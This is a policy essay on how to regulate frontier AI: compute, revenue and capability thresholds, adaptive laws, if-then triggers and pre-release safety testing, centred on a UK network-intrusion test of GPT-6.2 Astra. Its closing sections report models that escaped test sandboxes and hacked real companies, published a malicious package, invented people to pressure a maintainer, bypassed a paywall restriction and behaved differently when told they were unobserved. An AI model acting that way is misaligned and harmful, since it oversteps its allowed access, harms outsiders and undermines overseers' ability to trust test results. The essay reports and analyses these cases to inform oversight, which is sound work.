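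Winter and Bullock also want Congress to give CAISI, the US testing body, a firm legal basis and more money, and they suggest a reserve corps of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. Companies that want federal contracts would have to meet security standards against the theft of models. Congress would avoid broad *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, until it had decided on a federal approach. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. They think this was right because the moratorium would have displaced state laws without putting any federal rules in their place.

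Winter and Bullock argue that these measures would place only a negligible burden on companies, so taxpayers would bear nearly all of the cost. They argue that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on them. Given what is at stake, even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would be worth it in their view.

The claim that taxpayers would pay is mostly true. The essay acknowledges the exceptions, which are audits, legal defence against frivolous whistleblower claims and the risk of leaked trade secrets. The case for almost unlimited spending is weaker because, like the unequal-costs argument, it can justify almost any project. Hiring is also a constraint, as well as funding. The UK AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much funding as CAISI, but private companies can pay some experts orders of magnitude more than any government does, and slow hiring rules deter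 others.

### Whether capacity without stronger rules is enough

AI companies may like this strategy because it leaves them free to release what they choose. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a larger role for CAISI, and neither objected to the basic idea of the Biden-era reporting rule. Winter and Bullock reply that stricter policies, such as a treaty against frontier AI development, have no realistic chance of being adopted soon, so people who want them should keep campaigning but also support building capacity. Bullock (2026) adds that companies have their own reason to want capable regulators, because a competent agency can respond more precisely than an unprepared one if the public suddenly demands regulation.

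Industry support does not make a measure bad, and reporting duties and audits are binding, but the strategy includes no power to stop a dangerous release. The reply also holds only if capacity and stricter rules do not compete. Legislators may pass a disclosure law and consider the problem solved, or they may even trade one kind of measure for the other. Winter and Bullock expect Congress to override similar state laws when it passes federal transparency rules, which is reasonable only if the federal rules are at least as strong.

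A government that is able to act may still not do so. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks meant to last for years, but that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People dispute what each milestone means when it is reached. A commenter on Bullock's article called deciding when to use the option "the harder problem". Winter and Bullock expect that a strong response may be politically inevitable if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, and that better information would make the response less heavy-handed.

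Whether a system of testing and reporting is worth its cost can depend on how likely the government is to respond in time. Suppose the system costs $2 billion and would help prevent $25 billion of harm, with a 25% chance that starting now makes the difference. If the government then acts in time with probability u, the expected benefit is $25 billion × 0.25 × u, or about $6.3 billion × u, so the system is worth its cost only if u is above 32%. The real threshold would be somewhat lower, because customers, insurers and other researchers can use public reports even when the government does nothing.

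Winter and Bullock's evidence suggests that u may be low. They note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use this to argue against broad preemption, which would be hard to reverse, but it applies equally to granting the powers a government would need in a crisis. If Congress must still pass a law then, the government has information and staff but no quick way to use them. Such an option needs at least some of the legal authority in place beforehand.

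New regulatory powers could be abused. Regulators may find reasons to use them, and a government might turn them against its opponents. Winter and Bullock answer that reporting, testing and hiring give officials little power to threaten anyone, and that elected branches should supervise the agencies. They deliberately avoid proposing expanded emergency powers. As a warning, they cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a domestic company for its position in contract negotiations. They also suggest that officials should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

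White House supervision offers little protection if the White House itself is abusing the power. Another commenter on Bullock's article noted that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now remove at will. Courts and Congress would have to check such abuse, and powers that can affect a company more severely should have more specific limits.

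### Laws that governments can adjust

One way to keep a rule adjustable is a *delegated definition*, in which the legislature sets the outer limits of a law and an agency fills in the details. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends this arrangement, along with definitions that describe what a system does rather than how it works. By contrast, SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that figure would have taken a new bill. Winter and Bullock consider the limit to have become more or less obsolete within months, after the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending under $6 million on the final training run behind a leading model.

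Agencies can be slow too. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that a US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, and that the White House budget office reviews significant rules. There are exceptions for military matters, foreign affairs and emergencies. Skipping the comments saves time but shuts out the public. The Supreme Court has also recently limited how much authority Congress may delegate. Delegation works best for a narrow question, such as the value of a threshold, within limits that elected politicians have set.

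*Scheduled reviews* oblige a legislature or agency to re-examine a rule by a certain date. The EU's AI Act includes such reviews and lets regulators update several of its annexes, but some of its basic concepts are fixed. For example, it regulates models rather than the companies that make them, which has left it unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. The original proposal of 2021 regulated uses of AI, but negotiators were able to add rules for general-purpose models before the Act became law in 2024 because the text was still open. Critics often say that ChatGPT's arrival in 2022 proved the Act out of date before it passed, which Uuk (2026) calls an incomplete account in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Reviews are meant to create similar chances to change a law after it passes.

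A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, warns that waiting too long to regulate can create a new group of billionaires ready to capture the regulators. A temporary law lets a government regulate before that happens without committing itself permanently. Sunset clauses can also limit deregulation. For example, a House discussion draft of June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, according to AI Accelerator Institute's *The US AI rulebook is being rewritten*.

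A sunset clause is wise only if the rule should end when the legislature does nothing, and inaction is the most likely outcome in Congress. A burdensome rule, such as a release ban, should lapse unless its supporters can justify it again. A light reporting duty should continue, with a scheduled review, because otherwise it might lapse through neglect just before it is needed.

*Emergency powers* let the executive act at once, but they are the easiest of these devices to misuse. A safer version would define the emergency in advance, expire after a few weeks unless the legislature extended it, and let companies appeal to a court. Measures that rest on executive power can also end quickly. The Biden administration based its reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, and the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the underlying executive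 order.

Winter and Bullock also suggest *if-then commitments*, rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. These would partly solve the problem of political will, because legislators would make the decision before the crisis. Sarma and colleagues instead recommend signals that prompt a reassessment, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects alone or automating more than half of AI research. They advise against automatic responses because it is hard to specify in advance which capability will matter. As a compromise, the trigger could start a short review, with a temporary safeguard in force until the review ends.

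### The Montreal Protocol as a precedent

The 1987 Montreal Protocol shows how countries can sign a treaty on incomplete evidence and tighten it later. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. When governments signed the protocol in September 1987, scientists were still arguing over the cause of the loss, and aircraft were still collecting some of the decisive measurements.

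At first, industrialised countries agreed only to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, with stronger evidence, the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

Two provisions made this easier. The parties had to review the controls at least every four years from 1990, using assessments by expert panels. They could tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, if the majority accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption. The new limits then bound every party without further ratification, whereas adding a new chemical still required an amendment that each country had to ratify. A law with a delegated definition makes much the same division between changes that can be made under the existing law and changes that need a new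 one.

Winter and Bullock mention the Montreal Protocol only briefly, as a case where government intervention corrected a harm caused by markets. It has serious limits as a model for AI. CFCs did their damage over decades, so a treaty that was too weak in 1987 could still succeed after 1992. It was first tightened almost three years after it was signed, which is longer than the shortest AGI timelines. Scientists could also measure both CFCs and ozone, and had a chemical theory linking the two. There is no agreed measure of how close a model is to AGI or how much danger it adds.

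The incentives for phasing out CFCs were also different. People used CFCs to keep food cold, and chemical companies could sell them substitutes that did the same job. With AGI, companies and governments want the same capability that causes concern, and a country that kept developing it while others stopped might gain a lasting military advantage. Governments could still copy the Montreal Protocol's procedure by first agreeing to share test results and report serious incidents, then voting later on stricter duties. But a country outvoted on CFCs faced mainly a cost to some of its industries, and few governments would let other countries outvote them on a technology they consider vital to their defence.

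## Deciding which models the rules cover and when they take effect

A legislature that doesn't know when AGI will arrive can use if-then commitments, which tie a rule to an event instead of a date. If a model shows capability X, safeguard Y must be in place. Companies can put off most of the cost for decades if the capability takes that long to arrive, but the duty will begin in two years if the capability arrives then, provided that somebody notices and the safeguard is ready.

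### From company frameworks to law

Holden Karnofsky popularised the term in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In one of his examples, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. If the safeguard isn't ready, the developer delays deployment or, if necessary, development.

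Developers had already begun to make such commitments. Anthropic published a framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. A commitment to act unless the company can rule out a danger is stricter than a commitment to act once tests show one, because it also applies while the results are unclear.

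Under a voluntary commitment, a company chooses the capability threshold, judges whether its model has crossed it, and can rewrite the commitment later. California has written part of this approach into law. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, 2025 amendments to SB 53 required developers to put capability thresholds in their safety protocols, disclose when a model exceeded one, and document their response. The final law requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify potentially catastrophic capabilities and explain how they apply safeguards. Companies still choose the capabilities and safeguards, but outsiders can compare what companies promised with what they did.

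A law like this also needs its own threshold for which companies must make the commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that state and international frameworks largely agree on how to govern frontier AI but differ on what to govern.

### Four kinds of threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and reserves its stricter duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes covering developers that build models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

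The Secure AI Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, economic security, or public health or safety, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The bill has no compute threshold. A board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would design the tests and revise them periodically.

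**How four kinds of threshold compare**

| Threshold | What it catches | What it misses | How a company can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large training runs, including those for unreleased models | Dangerous models that took little compute; gains from letting a model reason for longer when in use | Stop just below the line; train a small model on a large one's answers |
| Measured capability | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that testers did not look for or could not bring out | Test half-heartedly; train the model to do badly on known tests |
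| Developer revenue | Companies that can afford to comply | Well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell yet | Delay sales; place the work in a separate company |
| Research spending | Well-funded laboratories, even without revenue | Cheap models that build on other people's research | Record research as some other cost |

Legislators favor compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can measure the model's capabilities. SB 53 covers a company that has only "initiated" the training of a model, if it intends to use enough compute. The law's revenue test takes effect later because it is based on the preceding calendar year. A company that first earned more than $500 million in 2026 becomes a large developer in 2027.

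Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations would then help determine which safeguards those models need. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

A fixed compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models over time. Our World in Data estimates that training compute grows about 4.3-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the compute used by today's largest models would be a tenth of what the largest models use 19 months later. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many such models or raise the threshold.

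Meanwhile, better methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If they cut it to a third every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 in just over two years. Raising the compute threshold exempts more ordinary models but also more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the opposite, so no single threshold can exempt the ordinary models and still cover the dangerous ones.

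A capability threshold avoids this trade-off but depends on good tests. The words "could be modified" in the Secure AI Act bill are useful because they cover models whose dangerous abilities appear only after someone removes their safeguards or trains them a little further. But tests now lose their usefulness within months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Once every new model passes a test, the test no longer shows which models need attention.

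Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, accepts compute as a workable proxy but wants definitions to focus on capability and be updated over time. California's law requires the state to review its definitions every year, but the criteria favour compute or money over capability. The California Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Outsiders often can't verify compute either. Our World in Data has no compute figure for about half of notable models, including many of the newest leading ones.

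Revenue and spending thresholds are meant to spare small companies, and they don't measure how dangerous a model is. The largest developers are far above them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in July 2026, 130 times the $500 million threshold. But a frontier developer can start out well below the thresholds. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and only $433 million in all of 2023, when it was already competing with OpenAI.

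Which companies a law covers depends as much on how it combines its tests as on the thresholds it sets. Adding a test that companies must also meet exempts more of them, while adding an alternative test exempts fewer. Anthropic's proposal covers a company only if it meets a compute test and either a revenue test or a spending test. A small company with a dangerous model is therefore exempt, but a rich laboratory that sells nothing can still be covered because of its spending.

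### Most Claude models of 2026 fall below California's line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan's figure provides an unusually concrete test of compute thresholds. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as adding that many took "considerably less". It also reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the training stage after the initial learning from text. SB 53 counts that stage too.

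The table applies five rules to two hypothetical Anthropic models. One of the rules is a Michigan bill, HB 4668, which has no compute test, according to the Reason Foundation.

**Which rules would cover two hypothetical Anthropic models**

| Rule | Test | Model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, counting all training | Covered | Covered only if its capabilities or impact are judged high enough |
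| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| Anthropic's proposal | Developer builds models above 10^25 FLOP and passes a revenue or spending test | Covered | Developer covered; its risk reports include every model it offers to customers |
| Secure AI Act (bill) | High performance on dangerous tasks | Depends on test results | Depends on test results |
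| Michigan HB 4668 (bill) | Developer spent $100 million in a year, and $5 million on one model | Developer covered | Developer covered |

In the EU, a model above the 10^25 threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it does not. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. California's SB 53 has no way to designate models below its threshold, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside its definition of a frontier model, however capable the model is.

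Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer, which SB 53 defines as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the compute threshold. Kaplan's statement covered only most released models, so there could be exceptions or unreleased models above the threshold. A reply to backslashN's post suggests that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic has duties under SB 53, but many of them apply only to its frontier models as the law defines them, which excludes some Claude models that advanced the frontier.

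Under the definition, compute also accumulates across successive versions of a model. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then runs three rounds of reinforcement learning at 10^25 each, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model, although no single stage exceeded the threshold. The count restarts if the developer trains a new version from scratch. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's large model is not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use".

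California could lower its compute threshold to 10^25 operations and rely on the revenue test to exempt small companies, much as Anthropic proposes. That would probably cover most of the models Kaplan described, though "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean less than 10^25 for some of them. California could also follow the EU and let an agency designate a model below the threshold based on evidence of its capabilities. This would work better if further efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to train capable models.

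Neither change can happen quickly. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and only the legislature can act on them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly, but legislators removed that power. Removing it was a mistake if one of the law's central numbers can become outdated within 15 months of the governor's signature.

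Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed a different measure. Pachocki suggested that laboratories set common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. This is an if-then commitment with a new kind of trigger. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, so a company cannot avoid the limit by training more efficiently. But it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at code and science. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

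### How RAND's indicators fared in 2026

A sign that AGI is closer than governments assumed can also serve as a trigger. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues compiled a table of such indicators for RAND, giving the state of each and what a change in it would mean. Within months, at least two of the entries were out of date.

In the table, RAND rated frontier models "well below expert level" on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and treated progress on it as evidence about whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. By RAND's standard, governments should now give less weight to the view that current methods cannot reason.

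The entry on security-sensitive abilities described models as having broad knowledge but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone. That summer, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, in effect to steal the answers. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

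The most important indicator for timelines is the share of AI research that is automated. Sarma and colleagues treat a share above 50% as a signal for a reassessment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

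On that measure, Anthropic had not reached 50% by August, but the share was rising by about four percentage points a month. At that rate, it would pass 50% in February 2027. If it instead followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, which is steepest in the middle, it would have passed 50% in October 2026. Two data points are too few to show which path the share followed. Anthropic's own models also produced the ratings behind the estimate, and other laboratories may be further ahead or behind.

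Other measures of automation produce very different results. By June 2026 Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so a trigger based on the share of code written by AI would already have fired. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. Both can be true because faster coding moves the delay to another step, which at Anthropic was human code review.

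Under Amdahl's law, if AI does a share f of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − f). A share of 26% gives a factor of 1.35, and 50% gives a factor of 2. RAND's trigger therefore corresponds roughly to a doubling of speed, although AI may also help people with the work they still lead. A law based on this trigger would have to define research and its automation by AI, and specify who measures the share. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor its figures, which would help with the measurement.

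### Whether a trigger should act automatically

Sarma and colleagues want their indicators to structure regular assessment, not to serve as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They point out that thresholds are hard to choose in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

The events of 2026 partly support this. If a law had imposed emergency safeguards when FrontierMath was solved, the trigger would have been skill in mathematics, which is a poor guide to whether a model can attack a hospital. But a rule meant for dangerous incidents was not triggered by the attack on Hugging Face. A California official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, whose list of reportable incidents includes deaths, injuries and some kinds of deception by a model, mostly outside evaluations. The drafters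 had not foreseen a test that would spread to another company's servers.

The case for automatic triggers is that officials who are only required to reassess may do nothing, especially when a company has billions of dollars at stake. If legislators set the trigger early, they decide before anyone knows which company it will affect first. Companies can prepare the required safeguard in advance, and a developer that has to stop and install it knows its rivals will face the same rule at the same point.

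An automatic trigger needs to be more precise when the action it sets off is more expensive. Suppose a trigger fires for ten models and only one is dangerous. If each firing delays a release at a cost of $200 million, the delays cost $2 billion, so the rule is worth having only if stopping the dangerous model prevents more harm than that. If each firing leads only to a $2 million evaluation, preventing more than $20 million of harm is enough. A crude trigger such as 10^25 FLOP can therefore start an evaluation automatically. A long delay needs either a trigger that is wrong much less often, such as a failed evaluation that a second team has confirmed, or a decision by an official who must meet a deadline and publish the reasons.

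## What a safety test before release involves and what it can show

An if-then rule is only as good as the test that triggers it. To show what such a test involves, this section follows one model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI and the British government both tested before its release in November 2026.

### From access to a written judgement

Pre-deployment testers need access to a model before its release to customers or the public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Four days later, OpenAI published the *system card*, a developer's account of a model and its test results. AISI ran the model without the safeguards that normally make it refuse to help with hacking, to measure what the model could do rather than what OpenAI would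 permit. To find out whether a model deceives people, testers also need its *chain of thought*, the notes it writes while working through a problem.

The testers then choose which dangers to look for, concentrating on severe and plausible harms such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control because they can't test for everything. OpenAI's top danger level for cyberattacks is "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches it if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish. Turning such a definition into a practical exercise can be the slowest part of the work. AISI spent five months building the simulated company network on which it tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

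The testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a process researchers call *elicitation*. A model that fails at first may succeed with better tools, more time or more *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, according to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The testers' budget therefore partly determines when they stop, and a criminal group might spend more than they did.

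Testers also need a baseline to compare the result with. They can measure how long a skilled person takes on the same task, or compare novices who use the model with novices who don't. Comparing the model with an earlier one is quicker, but shows only whether the danger has grown, and an easy test may not show even that. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave two OpenAI models a set of separate network attack tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. But on AISI's harder network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

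Next, testers turn the safeguards back on and try to get around them. OpenAI measured how often its models refused requests in *jailbreak* tests, which use prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. The refusal rate rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. However, users can try more than once, and OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. A change to the model can make an old jailbreak work again, so OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

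The last step is to write down what the results mean for the release. OpenAI first said that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and in November it rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical. Outsiders can check such judgements if the company shows them its evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's judgement about the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a law had tied duties to that threshold, somebody would have had to settle the disagreement.

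**What each step needs (rough estimates, except for the named examples)**

| Step | Time | Staff | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on access | Days to weeks | Lawyers and security staff | The model before release |
| Choosing risks and building tests | Months; five for AISI's network | Specialists in each risk | The developer's own risk thresholds |
| Drawing out ability | Days to weeks | Engineers who know the model and the field | Safeguards off, good tools, a large token budget |
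| Setting a baseline | Days for an earlier model, weeks or months for people | Skilled volunteers or paid experts | Earlier models on the same terms |
| Testing safeguards | Days to weeks, repeated after changes | People practised at getting around safeguards | The version that customers will use |
| Writing and checking the risk judgement | Weeks to months | Senior evaluators outside the development team | Internal documents and interviews |

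Running a test takes few resources compared with building it and interpreting the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on the AISI network cost roughly $2,000 in model usage, if the median run is typical. METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic included about 15 interviews and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year of work for one person.

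### The December 2026 network test

AISI's simulated network, Zero Energy, imitates the computer systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier tests of this kind, AISI planted a weak route for the model to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it planted none this time, so the models had to find their own way through.

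**Results on the Zero Energy network**

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of model usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Many headlines cited 5 hours and 18 minutes, the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do on its networks before. AISI spent five months building the network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, and some reports contrasted those months with the model's five hours. AISI has published no time for human attackers, so the only baseline is GPT-5.6 Sol.

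The high success rate is reliable despite the small number of runs, because if GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded less than 78% of the time, it would have had under a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). It is less certain how far the result applies to real companies. The network had automatic defences but no security team watching it, so the test could not show whether the models would escape detection or keep their access once defenders responded. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

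A more important problem is that the testers misconfigured the test, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a protected network from inside, but weaker evidence that they can break into one. AISI considers the result support for OpenAI's Critical rating, which is reasonable, although the test left out part of a full attack. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside and inside the network separately.

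OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on and said it had tightened them for riskier cybersecurity requests, so the result does not mean that any customer can use the model to break into a company's systems. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it continues to monitor. But anyone who got around the safeguards, misused approved access or stole a copy of the model could use abilities close to those AISI measured.

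### Why passing is weaker evidence than failing

A model fails a safety test if testers find a dangerous ability, and passes if they find none. GPT-6.2 Astra failed because it solved the network. One clear success proves that an ability exists, but even many unsuccessful attempts may mean only that the testers did not find the right approach.

If a model can break into a certain network in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 54% chance of failing all of 12 test runs, and the testers may conclude that it is safe. An attacker who spends $16,800 on 100 attempts, at $168 each, has a 99% chance of at least one success. AISI accepts that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and it describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

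Two teams can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but the model then took over AISI's hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be correct, because the targets differed and AISI's test gave extra access. But a regulator who had read only Irregular's report would have been too reassured.

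A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic found a small example when it questioned Claude Mythos 5 about an attack the model had carried out. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answers. If a model behaves better when observed, a test will make it look safer than it is. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated versions of that attack, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were not real, and some of them might have stopped if they had thought real people were at risk.

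Results also go out of date quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI can still use the network to compare the speed and cost of strong models, but no longer to find out whether a model is strong enough to get through. A pass also applies only to the version tested, with the tools available at the time.

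A model's failure on a safety test can also be misleading. The extra access in AISI's test may have made the models look more capable than they are, and a failure in a test without safeguards overstates the danger of a well-protected product. Still, these errors are easier to correct than a missed ability, because testers can rerun the recorded attack under stricter conditions.

### Tests that reached real systems

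Testing can itself harm outsiders, as became clear in July 2026. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three more break-ins, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment, they could reach the internet.

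Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. The model attacked the real company instead, took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

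Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they explained away evidence that the internet was real and pursued their task recklessly. When Anthropic restarted the research model at various points in its attack, the model usually continued, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

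AISI also had an incident, but in its case it had connected the models to the internet on purpose. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, the agents acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were runs of Claude Mythos 5, which did this in about one in five of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed strange data transfers on July 28 and stopped the tests within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on July 25.

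Google and Meta also disclosed that models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations, as Johnson (2026) notes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on US government websites. In one type, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real site, and in another it got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

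Testing is still worthwhile after these incidents, since untested models would be no safer. But a test of a dangerous ability needs its own safeguards. Disconnecting the test from the internet protects outsiders but makes it less realistic, because real attackers are online. AISI used to consider open internet access an acceptable risk and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires testers to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding monitoring that can block an action while the test is running. The testers also misconfigured Zero Energy, but it ran offline, so the model could not reach outside systems over the internet.

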